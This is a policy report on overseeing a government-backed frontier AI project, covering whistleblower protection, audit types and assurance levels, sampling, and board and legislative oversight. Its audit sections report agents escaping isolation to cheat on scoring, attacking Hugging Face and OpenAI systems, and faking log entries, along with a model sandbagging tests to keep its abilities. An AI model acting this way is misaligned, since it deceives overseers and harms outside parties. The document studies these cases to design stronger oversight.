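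Most of the project's staff work for companies or laboratories, so the law protecting federal employees who report wrongdoing doesn't cover them. Congress extended protection to contractors' staff in a 2013 pilot scheme and made it permanent in 2016. This protection covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", among other things. That standard may be hard to meet when specialists disagree about how likely an AI danger is. The law applies to contractors and grantees, but it is less clear whether it covers "other transaction" agreements. The master agreement should promise the same protection to everyone on the project.

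State laws protect only some of these people. According to California Workplace Law Blog's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), California's law bars retaliation, lets employees ask a court to order an employer to stop it, and provides for anonymous reports. The law protects disclosures to regulators or the employer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But its specific protections apply to employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, so an ordinary software engineer who found a problem might not qualify. New York's law has no whistleblower protection, CSIS notes.

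Hastings-Woodhouse describes two fixes Congress could make. It could explicitly protect people who use official dissent channels, since the federal office that handles whistleblower cases calls their current status "untested". It could also protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, without requiring proof of a specific danger. This looser standard would probably produce more mistaken complaints. That seems acceptable when the complaint goes to a qualified official who can keep a secret, but much less so if the standard also protected someone who published a model's weights.

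### When the evidence is classified

Under US whistleblower law, a federal employee can take classified evidence to an inspector general and, under certain conditions, to Congress, but the law doesn't protect a person who gives it to a newspaper. Intelligence agency staff follow separate rules. Under a 1998 law, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

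An official can block this route by arguing that a complaint doesn't meet the definition. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld from Congress a complaint that the inspector general had judged urgent and credible. Justice Department lawyers had advised him that it didn't qualify. An engineer who found that her project was hiding a dangerous test result could face the same argument and would have no lawful way to make the evidence public.

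Her employer could also retaliate by having her clearance suspended, which would end her work on the weights without anyone formally dismissing her. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals couldn't review the merits of a clearance denial. Later laws let people challenge retaliatory decisions through inspectors general, but the engineer may be out of work while she waits.

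The example project can narrow this gap through its own agreement. The agreement can name an inspector and several lawyers who already hold the necessary clearances, so that nobody has to look for them during a crisis. It can require that, except in an emergency, someone outside the project approve any suspension of a dissenter's clearance that would take effect within a year of her complaint. It can let staff send an unclassified notice that identifies the relevant document by number without describing its contents, and the second government body could then ask for the document. Staff from the allied government also need to be able to reach their own inspector, because they may not trust a foreign inspector with their careers.

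These measures don't replace legislation. A contract can't protect an employee from prosecution for disclosing secrets to someone not authorized to receive them, and it can't force a minister to pass a complaint to the legislature.

### Signs that reporting is failing

Too many reports can be as harmful as too few. If the project tested for 20 listed capabilities each month and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would produce about 12 false alarms a year. If the tests also detected three real capabilities that year, four out of five reports would be wrong, and officials would soon learn to ignore them. Repeating each positive test before reporting it would cut false alarms to fewer than one a year, provided the errors were independent. The 24-hour deadline leaves time to repeat a test, but the project shouldn't delay an urgent message to do so.

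Overloaded recipients take longer to acknowledge reports, ask fewer questions and make fewer decisions based on what they read. The policy analyst Adam Thierer warns in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that disclosure mandates can backfire by producing little useful information, and he prefers to concentrate on critical incidents. That is a sensible approach for reports to a minister. Near misses can go to specialists, who can look for patterns without disturbing anyone else.

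Vague thresholds are harder to spot because the reports that do arrive may look fine. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to the US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, which Congress passed in 2022 and which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The project can check its own definition by asking each company and laboratory which of ten invented events it would report. If one picks eight and another picks three, the definition needs to be clearer. Another sign of a vague threshold is that lawyers regularly spend longer deciding whether to report an event than engineers spend investigating it.

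The main sign of retaliation is silence, which leaders can easily mistake for satisfaction. If 1,500 people working on a dangerous technology file no dissents in a year, the project should run an anonymous survey asking whether they had concerns and why they kept quiet. The project should also track what happens to people who do speak up. An inspector could check each dissenter's pay, assignments and clearance for two years afterward and ask for an explanation if the person was moved to a less important job.

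## Audits of money, security and safety

Staff can be honestly mistaken in what they report, and some will leave things out, so an audit checks their reports against evidence that an outsider has gathered. An audit can examine how the project spent its money, how well it protects its information, or whether its models and working practices are safe. A project can pass one of these audits and fail another. For example, an accountant may confirm that a company bought the security equipment it billed for without knowing whether the equipment was ever used.

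| | Spending audit | Security audit | Safety audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | GAO, inspectors general and private accountants; the European Court of Auditors for EU money | Government inspectors for classified work; private firms for the rest | Specialist testing organisations and government testing centres |
| Standard | Government auditing standards and the funding rules | International security standards; national rules for protected information | None settled; auditors use laws, early industry norms and the developer's own promises |
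| Access needed | Invoices, contracts, time sheets, equipment | Networks, buildings, access logs, permission to attempt a break-in | Models, test and training records, minutes of decisions, staff |
| What a clean result shows | The money went where the rules allow, apart from small errors | The required protections existed and worked when the auditor checked | The auditor found no serious gap between the safety claims and the evidence |
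| What it doesn't show | That the money bought a capable or safe model | That a determined state couldn't get in | That the model is harmless, or that nobody hid anything |

### Money and security

GAO works for Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term, so presidents can't easily pressure it. Inspectors general work inside the departments they examine and report to both the department head and Congress. They know their departments better than GAO does but have less protection. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but didn't reinstate them.

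The European Court of Auditors checks a sample of EU payments each year and estimates what share of the money was spent in breach of the rules. Its estimate for 2024 was 3.6 percent, above the 2 percent it treats as tolerable. The Court points out that the estimate does not measure fraud or waste. For an AI project, it would reflect a skipped step in a tender but not the quality of the resulting model.

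Computing time is harder to audit than cash because there may be no invoice. EUROPA, for instance, receives a share of the EU's supercomputers, so an auditor has to compare the hours promised with the machines' usage logs. The logs also help with safety, because far more computation than the declared training runs needed may mean that someone trained a model without telling the overseers. The example project spends most of its $4 billion a year on computing, so its spending and safety auditors should work from the same logs.

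Security audits come in several kinds. A company can obtain a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard, by showing that it identifies its security risks and manages them systematically. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer needs to check that they include the computers that hold the model weights. US defence contractors that handle controlled unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements. A penetration test is more direct, because the auditor hires people to try to break in. If they fail after two weeks, that is some evidence that the project can keep out ordinary criminals, but little evidence that it can keep out a foreign intelligence service that can spend years trying.

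AI developers also have to consider break-ins by their own models, which most of these standards didn't anticipate. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents got into a cluster of the company's computers and obtained secret keys, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A security auditor at the example project should check what a model could reach from inside the network and what a thief could reach from outside.

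### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for safety audits. Independent experts would use non-public information to verify developers' claims, and would examine the whole organisation as well as its products. An auditor who tests only the released model may overlook a more capable one that staff already use internally. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such audits, so they stand to benefit from demand for them.

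The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusion. They don't rate the developer, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

AAL-1, limited assurance, takes between a few weeks and a few months. The auditor queries several versions of one AI system remotely and can turn off the filters that block dangerous requests. She sees a few internal documents, interviews key staff and otherwise relies on what the company tells her. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or an obvious mismatch between a policy and the company's documents. She will probably miss abilities that only skilled prompting reveals, as well as training runs that nobody mentioned. According to the paper, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and the best current practice already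 reaches this level.

At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditor spends months on the work and relies mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She repeats some of the company's own tests, reads logs and records of past decisions, examines some of the model's inner workings, and confirms that the model she tested is the one in use. She can catch carelessness, selective reporting of favourable tests, and rules that staff ignore. She still assumes that the parts she didn't sample resemble those she did and that nobody is actively deceiving her. The paper estimates a cost of $1 million or more and recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

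At AAL-3 (high assurance), auditors stay for several years, have full access to every model, and may examine any system or decision. They watch major training runs as they happen and account for the computing power used, so they should notice a large undisclosed run. Tampering with the monitoring equipment or a conspiracy among several parties could still fool them. Funding for the audit must come from someone other than the company being audited.

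AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers who assume that the developer will cheat if it can. Several teams work independently, make unannounced visits, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They aim to detect even fairly small hidden training runs. The paper compares this level to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty and predicts that governments would have to take part. In January 2026 it said AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment. It loosely estimates that either would cost several million dollars a year, about a thousandth of the example project's budget.

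The example project could reasonably start at AAL-2 and add the computing records from AAL-3, since the government already pays for most of the machines. If the allied government suspects that the lead government would hide a training run from it, it will need its own people on the audit team, because an audit by the lead government's inspectors won't reassure it.

An audit's conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and become invalid when those change. The example project's certificate could expire the next time effective compute doubles, when the project must retest its models anyway.

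### Degrees of access

What an auditor can discover depends on what the project lets her see and do. Each row of the table adds to the access in the row above it. The safe methods are suggestions for the example project.

| Access | What the auditor can do with it | Safe way to grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the finished model | Measure what an ordinary user could get from it | Remote connection with high usage limits |
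| Questions with the safeguards off, plus the model's written reasoning | Estimate the harm if the safeguards fail | Remote connection for named people, with a record of each session |
| Use of the weights | Study the model's internal signals, or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities | A guarded room or sealed computing system on the project's premises |
| Code, training data and computing records | Check how the project made the model and whether it made others | On site, with each auditor seeing only part |
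| Minutes, incident files and staff | Compare the written rules with what people do | Private interviews without managers present |

The simplest way to let an auditor use the weights without taking them away is to have her work in a guarded room. She uses the project's computers, or a laptop that the project issues and monitors, and leaves with only her notes, after someone has checked them for secrets. Companies considering a merger use a similar arrangement. A "clean team" studies both firms' confidential files but takes no part in their commercial decisions. At the example project, a clean team could see the code of all three companies, because its members would not have jobs at any of them in which they could use the secrets.

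The auditor also needs to keep her test questions secret, because engineers who saw them could train the project's next model to answer them, making the test worthless. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read, can protect both sides' secrets. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the tests, and only the results come out. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this approach by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using software from the non-profit OpenMined. It worked on small systems that weren't in commercial use, so the example project couldn't yet depend on it for its largest model.

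Developers may still refuse a request. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need qualify their opinion or decline to give one. The paper recommends that safety auditors similarly draw a negative conclusion when a developer refuses without justification, which would reduce the benefit of stalling. In the example project, the second government body that receives the risk reports could settle disputes about access within a week.

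### How much a sample can show

Auditors can't read every record, so they take samples. Suppose the example project keeps 100,000 access records a year and 1 percent of them break a rule. A record picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being clean. The chance that 300 randomly picked records are all clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, so an auditor who checks 300 records has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

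To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation when the violation rate is p, an auditor needs a random sample of about 3/p records. A rate of 0.1 percent would therefore require about 3,000 records. If she checks 300 out of 100,000 records and finds no violations, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but there could still be almost 1,000 violations. That may be good enough for travel expenses. But if only one record shows a theft of the model weights, the sample has only a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

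The calculation also assumes that the bad records are still in the set the auditor samples from. If staff deleted 900 of the 1,000 bad records before the audit, her chance of finding at least one of the remaining 100 would fall to about 26 percent. If they deleted all 1,000, she would find none, however many records she sampled.

An auditor can miss clustered violations if she samples only some teams or months. Suppose the records come from 50 teams of equal size and one team is responsible for all 1,000 violations. A random sample drawn from all the records still has a 95 percent chance of including a violation. But if the auditor visits five teams and reads 60 records at each, she has only a 10 percent chance of visiting the team responsible. She could also miss violations that occurred in spring if she reads only the latest month's records.

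An auditor can find some hidden records by comparing two lists that different people or machines produced. A midnight login to the model weights should match a badge scan at the door, and a month of high electricity use should match a declared training run. The auditor should also check every record in the few places where one violation would be a disaster. In the example project, 60 people can reach the weights, so it is feasible to check all of their large file transfers.

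### The Hugging Face investigation

The best public example of an outside investigation into an AI incident concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to study how its agents had behaved. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They reported their findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

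OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check their records to see how they got those answers. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

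OpenAI first gave the investigators two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It also gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke with nine of its researchers. The Indian Express reported that the investigators did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until their last day.

The evidence also improved between visits. The roughly 285 agent records OpenAI supplied at first came from a search for signs of the break-in, so they over-represented the agents that had done the most damage. For the last visit, OpenAI added the records of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in their files. They concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant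 activity. This comparison of two lists, described above, let them check completeness without relying on OpenAI's assurances.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed which seven questions the team could address, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. They couldn't question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They also couldn't examine the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period they were studying. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, as saying that this break-in probably matters more for understanding how severe the incident was.

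OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But a firm hired to support OpenAI's own account has a different role from an auditor who can publish a separate one.

The investigation doesn't fit any of the four assurance levels. The team saw more of the agents' private reasoning than an AAL-1 auditor might, but had less time and couldn't question the main model. Shortly before the investigation began, METR called for outside experts to have broader access in such cases, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The example project could provide for this by keeping a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident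 on an isolated machine. It could also let investigators choose the dates and questions.

The team had too much material to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. It often accepted the agents' excuses, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called it "very credulous". In one case it missed a large amount of data, and the team didn't notice for some time. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that investigator Ryan Greenblatt expects future models to be more likely to sabotage such work. An auditor could reduce this risk by using models from different developers and having people check a random sample of their conclusions.

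### Government tests and the White House Accord

The US government has been testing frontier models before their release, with the companies' consent. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements they had made in 2024. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It mainly assesses whether a model could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons.

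These agreements are voluntary, and no law guarantees the centre's existence. The tests also cover only part of a safety audit. A government tester may learn that a model can write an attack program, but not whether the company would notice if the model used it.

In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, and to take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing but no longer made the results public. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, as the earlier discussion of classification explained, but outsiders cannot judge the tester if every conclusion is withheld.

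By contrast, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves most of the work to the companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The companies accepted no new legal duties and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, don't have to use a common auditor or a single testing method.

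Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor who starts on 31 December would have a month before the committee meets. That might be enough for a quick audit at the first assurance level, but not for one at the second. The standards for the controls also aren't due until the end of that month, so the auditor could spend most of it without knowing what to check against.

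### Whether the government's tester is independent

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after the President changed the government's term for AI. According to an October news report, summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason for the plan was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

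In November two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The officials spoke anonymously and the White House didn't answer specific questions, so the details remain uncertain. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* adds that the centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

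Some people see advantages in the arrangement because a tester close to the President may get more money and attention. Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. AP gives no example of this, but outsiders would struggle to find one because the centre no longer publishes its results.

Independence matters even more when the government is paying for the model. In Genesis, the Energy Secretary reports to the President through the science adviser, and CAISSI's staff would reportedly answer to that adviser and one other official. If the example project used CAISSI as its safety auditor, the same White House office might hear both the project's claims and the auditor's doubts about them before anyone else did. The project could still use CAISSI's technical skills, but an auditor that doesn't answer to that office, such as GAO or a body the legislature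 creates, should be able to receive the unedited results.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on their clients for work have a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and slightly more from selling it other services. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and by restricting the other services those auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

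The best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging an AI model is much harder than measuring pollution, and repeating a test may not settle a disagreement, but an auditor who wants to be hired again faces much the same pressure.

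METR takes no fee from the companies it investigates, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits at OpenAI. Companies still have some power over it because they can stop inviting it. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that their work relies on good relations with companies, and that worries about discouraging future invitations had influenced some judgement calls in editing the report. They stood by their conclusions.

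The example project can remove most of this power through its master agreement. Each partner pays a fixed amount into a fund at the start of the year. The second government body picks the auditor for a three-year term. The project can't dismiss her or delay her payment because it dislikes a finding. Lead auditors hold no shares in the three companies. The allied government can choose one additional auditor.

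### The shortage of cleared experts

Few people know enough about frontier training to audit it, and many of them used to work for AI companies and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting such people work on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no stake. They also want waiting periods for people who move between a company and its auditor, but accept that long ones might leave too few experts.

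Governments can have the same difficulty when they hire. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI after moving across the country and giving up his Anthropic shares. He was out within four days, reportedly because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Experts who see this may reasonably decide to stay in industry.

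Secrecy makes the shortage worse. The example project's weights are classified Secret, so auditors need a clearance to use them, and getting one can take many months, far too long to wait after an incident. The project could sponsor clearances for about 20 outside experts in its first year and draw its six-person audit teams from them. Experts without clearances could still design tests for others to run, review the unclassified conclusions and examine how the project makes decisions. A larger pool gives more people a chance to leak, so most of its members should have no access until they are needed for an audit.

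### Models that behave differently when tested

Even an auditor with full access, independent funding and the right clearance can get a wrong answer if the model behaves differently during the test. In 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research found that a version of Anthropic's Claude scored markedly lower on arithmetic questions when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging.

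The agents in the Hugging Face incident studied how to fake or delete parts of their own records, and investigators found small faked entries in roughly 7 percent of the files they reviewed. These entries were experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators acknowledged that successful tampering might leave no trace in the file. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely only on a record that the model could have altered.

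If a model recognises every test and hides an ability each time, 300 tests will produce the same wrong answer as one. The earlier sampling calculation doesn't apply here because it relies on records staying the same no matter who inspects them.

Auditors can partly compensate for models that recognise tests or hide abilities. They can make tests resemble ordinary work, or study logs of real use that the model had no reason to treat as a test. With access to the weights, they can briefly retrain the model on the task, which often brings out an ability it was hiding, or look for internal signals that it has recognised a test. They also need to examine each step an agent took. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told AP that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

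All of these remedies require more access than asking a finished model questions remotely, so the risk of sandbagging is a strong reason to give auditors the deeper kinds of access. The example project could also reduce the harm from a wrong answer. Until the auditor can rule out that a model is hiding an ability, the project can keep the model away from the internet and outside systems, even if it has passed every test so far.

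## Oversight by a board, the legislature and the public

An auditor can report that a model may be hiding an ability, but she lacks the legal power to stop the project from training a larger one. A board can hold that power over individual training runs, while the legislature controls the law and the money. Voters can replace the legislators, but they need to know something about the project to judge how well anyone supervised it.

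### What the board decides

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to get consent from a civilian board of technical experts before it takes its riskiest steps. The board would rule on each large training run at a new level of compute, and on the kinds of research for which staff may use an unreleased model. It would review the same model before and after its main training, before staff start using it, and whenever someone wants to give it access to new systems or data.

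At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe enough. If they couldn't make one, the project would not proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of the time, and concluded that pauses were likely. A government that creates such a board should therefore budget for periods when its expensive computers must be used for other work.

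She would let a simple majority settle matters that are easy to reverse, such as a new testing method, and require a larger majority for serious or irreversible steps. The table gives illustrative thresholds for the example project, assuming a board with five voting members.

| Decision | Votes needed out of five |
|---|---|
| Change a test method or a reporting rule | 3 |
| Train a model with twice the effective compute of the last approved one | 4 |
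| Let staff use a new model, or give a model new access | 4 |
| Resume work after a pause | 4 |
| Publish the weights or transfer them to a partner | 5 |

Suppose each member of a five-person board has an independent 30 percent chance of misjudging a safety case. If approval requires three votes, the board would approve an unsafe case about 16 percent of the time and refuse a safe one equally often. Requiring four votes would reduce wrongful approvals to about 3 percent but raise wrongful refusals to 47 percent. The higher refusal rate seems acceptable if the team can improve its case and return two weeks later, but the four-vote rule would be a poor way to choose a test method.

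The board members' mistakes won't be independent if all five rely on the same briefing from the project's staff. In the extreme case, they would all be wrong together, and the voting rule would make no difference. The auditors and the risk-monitoring team should therefore brief the board separately.

The board would hold about ten votes a year, not counting requests for new access, if the project trained a new largest model each time effective compute doubled (about 3.3 times a year) and each model passed three checkpoints. Members could hardly study that many safety cases in their spare time.

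### Who sits on it

Hastings-Woodhouse's main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The President appoints up to five members and the Senate confirms them. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. If the AI board had the same party limit, its four-vote rule would prevent one party's members from approving a dangerous step alone.

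Deciding who counts as an expert on AI risk is hard. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against relying on publication records, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. In the same survey, familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how people judged the risk. A President who appointed only people familiar with them might therefore get a board that had largely made up its mind, and the board's opponents would point this out after its first refusal. At least one or two members should have tested dangerous systems in another field, such as weapons or aviation.

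The three companies should have no votes, since they would be judging their own work. The allied government has a seat under the master agreement. If the lead government were the United States, however, the ally's member probably couldn't cast a binding vote, because the Constitution prescribes how people who exercise federal authority are appointed. That member could still see everything the others see and attach a written objection to any decision.

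The AI board's powers need a firm legal basis. The nuclear safety board can enter the sites and demand a reply to its recommendations, but the Energy Department may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, makes rules that bind reactor operators, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI board similar binding powers. A master agreement could bind the companies to the board's decisions, but it would do little to stop a President from ordering the funding department to ignore them.

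### Whether experts would be overruled

Experts without political support are easy to ignore. In 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on atomic policy, had a panel of four physicists who weren't full members. About 70 other scientists signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning, but President Truman probably never saw it.

In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 after a hearing in which the government used his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him.

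The members of Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have a legal veto, which none of these scientists had. A President who disagreed with the board would have to change the law, break it or replace the members. Replacing them would probably be easiest. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said he had been given no cause. The Supreme Court let several dismissals at other independent agencies take effect that year while lawsuits over them continued.

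A President can also leave seats empty. The board that hears federal employees' appeals didn't have enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. The AI project's law should therefore say that vacancies don't lower the number of votes needed for approval, so that a board with too few members can't approve anything.

The board's work can't be purely technical. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to judge whether a step is safe and leave strategy to others, but she concedes that there is no clear line between the two. A President who believes that a rival state is about to overtake the project may accept a risk that the board won't. He could reasonably argue that voters elected him, not the board, to make that choice.

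The example project could deal with this by letting the head of government override a refusal in writing, with reasons. The legislature's leaders would get a copy within 24 hours, and the project would wait seven days before acting, except in an emergency. This would weaken Hastings-Woodhouse's design, which gives the board the final decision on whether training resumes. But a leader who can lawfully overrule the board has less reason to dismiss its members, and has to take responsibility for the decision.

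Project leaders could also avoid a vote without defying the board. If the rule compared each training run with the previous one, leaders could increase effective compute by 1.9 times twice in a row and reach 3.6 times the original level without a vote. The table above therefore compares each run with the last approved model. Leaders might also move a run to a company's private machines or into a separate secret programme. To prevent this, the agreement can require a vote on any large run that uses the project's staff, methods or computers, wherever it takes place.

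### How secret programmes reach the legislature

US law requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert operations, he may limit notice to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. Since 2010 he has also had to give the other committee members a general description.

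The Defense Department has separate rules for special access programmes, which limit access more tightly than ordinary classification does. It sends the defence committees a yearly report with each programme's budget and main milestones, and must notify them 30 days before starting a new programme. The Secretary may give particularly sensitive information only to the committees' chairs and senior minority members. A similar law covers the Energy Department's defence work.

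A frontier AI project might fall outside all of these rules. If a science office ran it, the legislators best able to ask technical questions about it might sit on committees that rarely handle secrets, and the intelligence committees might have no authority over it. The law that creates the project should name the committees that oversee it.

Telling only a few leaders also works badly for technical programmes. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned about a secret surveillance programme but wasn't allowed to discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and couldn't fully evaluate it. A senator who received a safety case for a frontier model under the same conditions would have much the same difficulty. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their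 staff do, so the committees overseeing the example project should each have at least two cleared technical advisers.

Written reports can be more useful than private briefings because someone can check them later. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Department must send Congress its inspector general's findings twice a year and then publish them within 60 days, leaving out any material that would threaten national security. She suggests the AI project could have its own special inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee reconstruction in Afghanistan.

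Germany relies more on a small standing panel to oversee its intelligence services. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, elects the panel from among its members. The panel can demand files, question staff and visit offices. The government may withhold information on limited grounds, such as protecting a source, but must explain why. The panel meets in secret, but it can publish its assessment of a particular matter if two-thirds of the members present agree. Any member may then publish a dissent. A separate committee examines the services' secret budgets.

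The right to publish gives the panel some influence over a government that ignores it. But the panel's powers cover only the intelligence services, so Germany would need a new law to put a research ministry that joined a frontier AI project under similar scrutiny.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once created a committee to oversee a single secret technology. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, set up by the 1946 act that also created Restricted Data, had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of the nine could be from the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence agencies. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, and it later gained a say over the commission's whole annual budget. Its members and staff stayed for years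 and came to know the subject well.

Critics said the committee became the programme's advocate. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman to build the hydrogen bomb against the scientists' advice. William Borden, who had run the committee's staff, wrote the letter to the FBI that led to Oppenheimer's hearing. Several leading members came from states with large atomic sites, so their voters benefited when the programme grew. The committee also promoted civilian nuclear power while overseeing the agency responsible for its safety.

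The committee did force an important disclosure in one case, though it didn't stop the project. In 1956 the commission let a company start building a reactor near Detroit, although the commission's own safety advisers had serious doubts, which it didn't publish. Senator Clinton Anderson, then the committee's chairman, objected, and the next year Congress required the commission to publish such advice. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, without causing a serious release of radiation.

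Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, after splitting the Atomic Energy Commission's safety work from its promotion of nuclear energy. An AI project would benefit from a committee with the same expertise and access. To make that committee less likely to become an advocate for the project, the example project's legislature could limit members to six years of service and give a second committee, with no say over the project's growth, access to the same documents. It could also reserve some seats for members whose districts have no project sites.

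### What the November 2026 elections can change

If a chamber of Congress changes hands in the November 2026 elections, the new majority will choose the committee chairs when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Chairs decide which hearings to hold and can usually issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents). A committee that had only requested the White House's testing rules could then subpoena them.

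The President would keep control of classification and could veto a new disclosure law, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. He could also resist a subpoena, and the court fight might last longer than it takes to train several models. Congress can often act faster through funding. For example, it could make part of the Genesis Mission's funding depend on an unclassified report.

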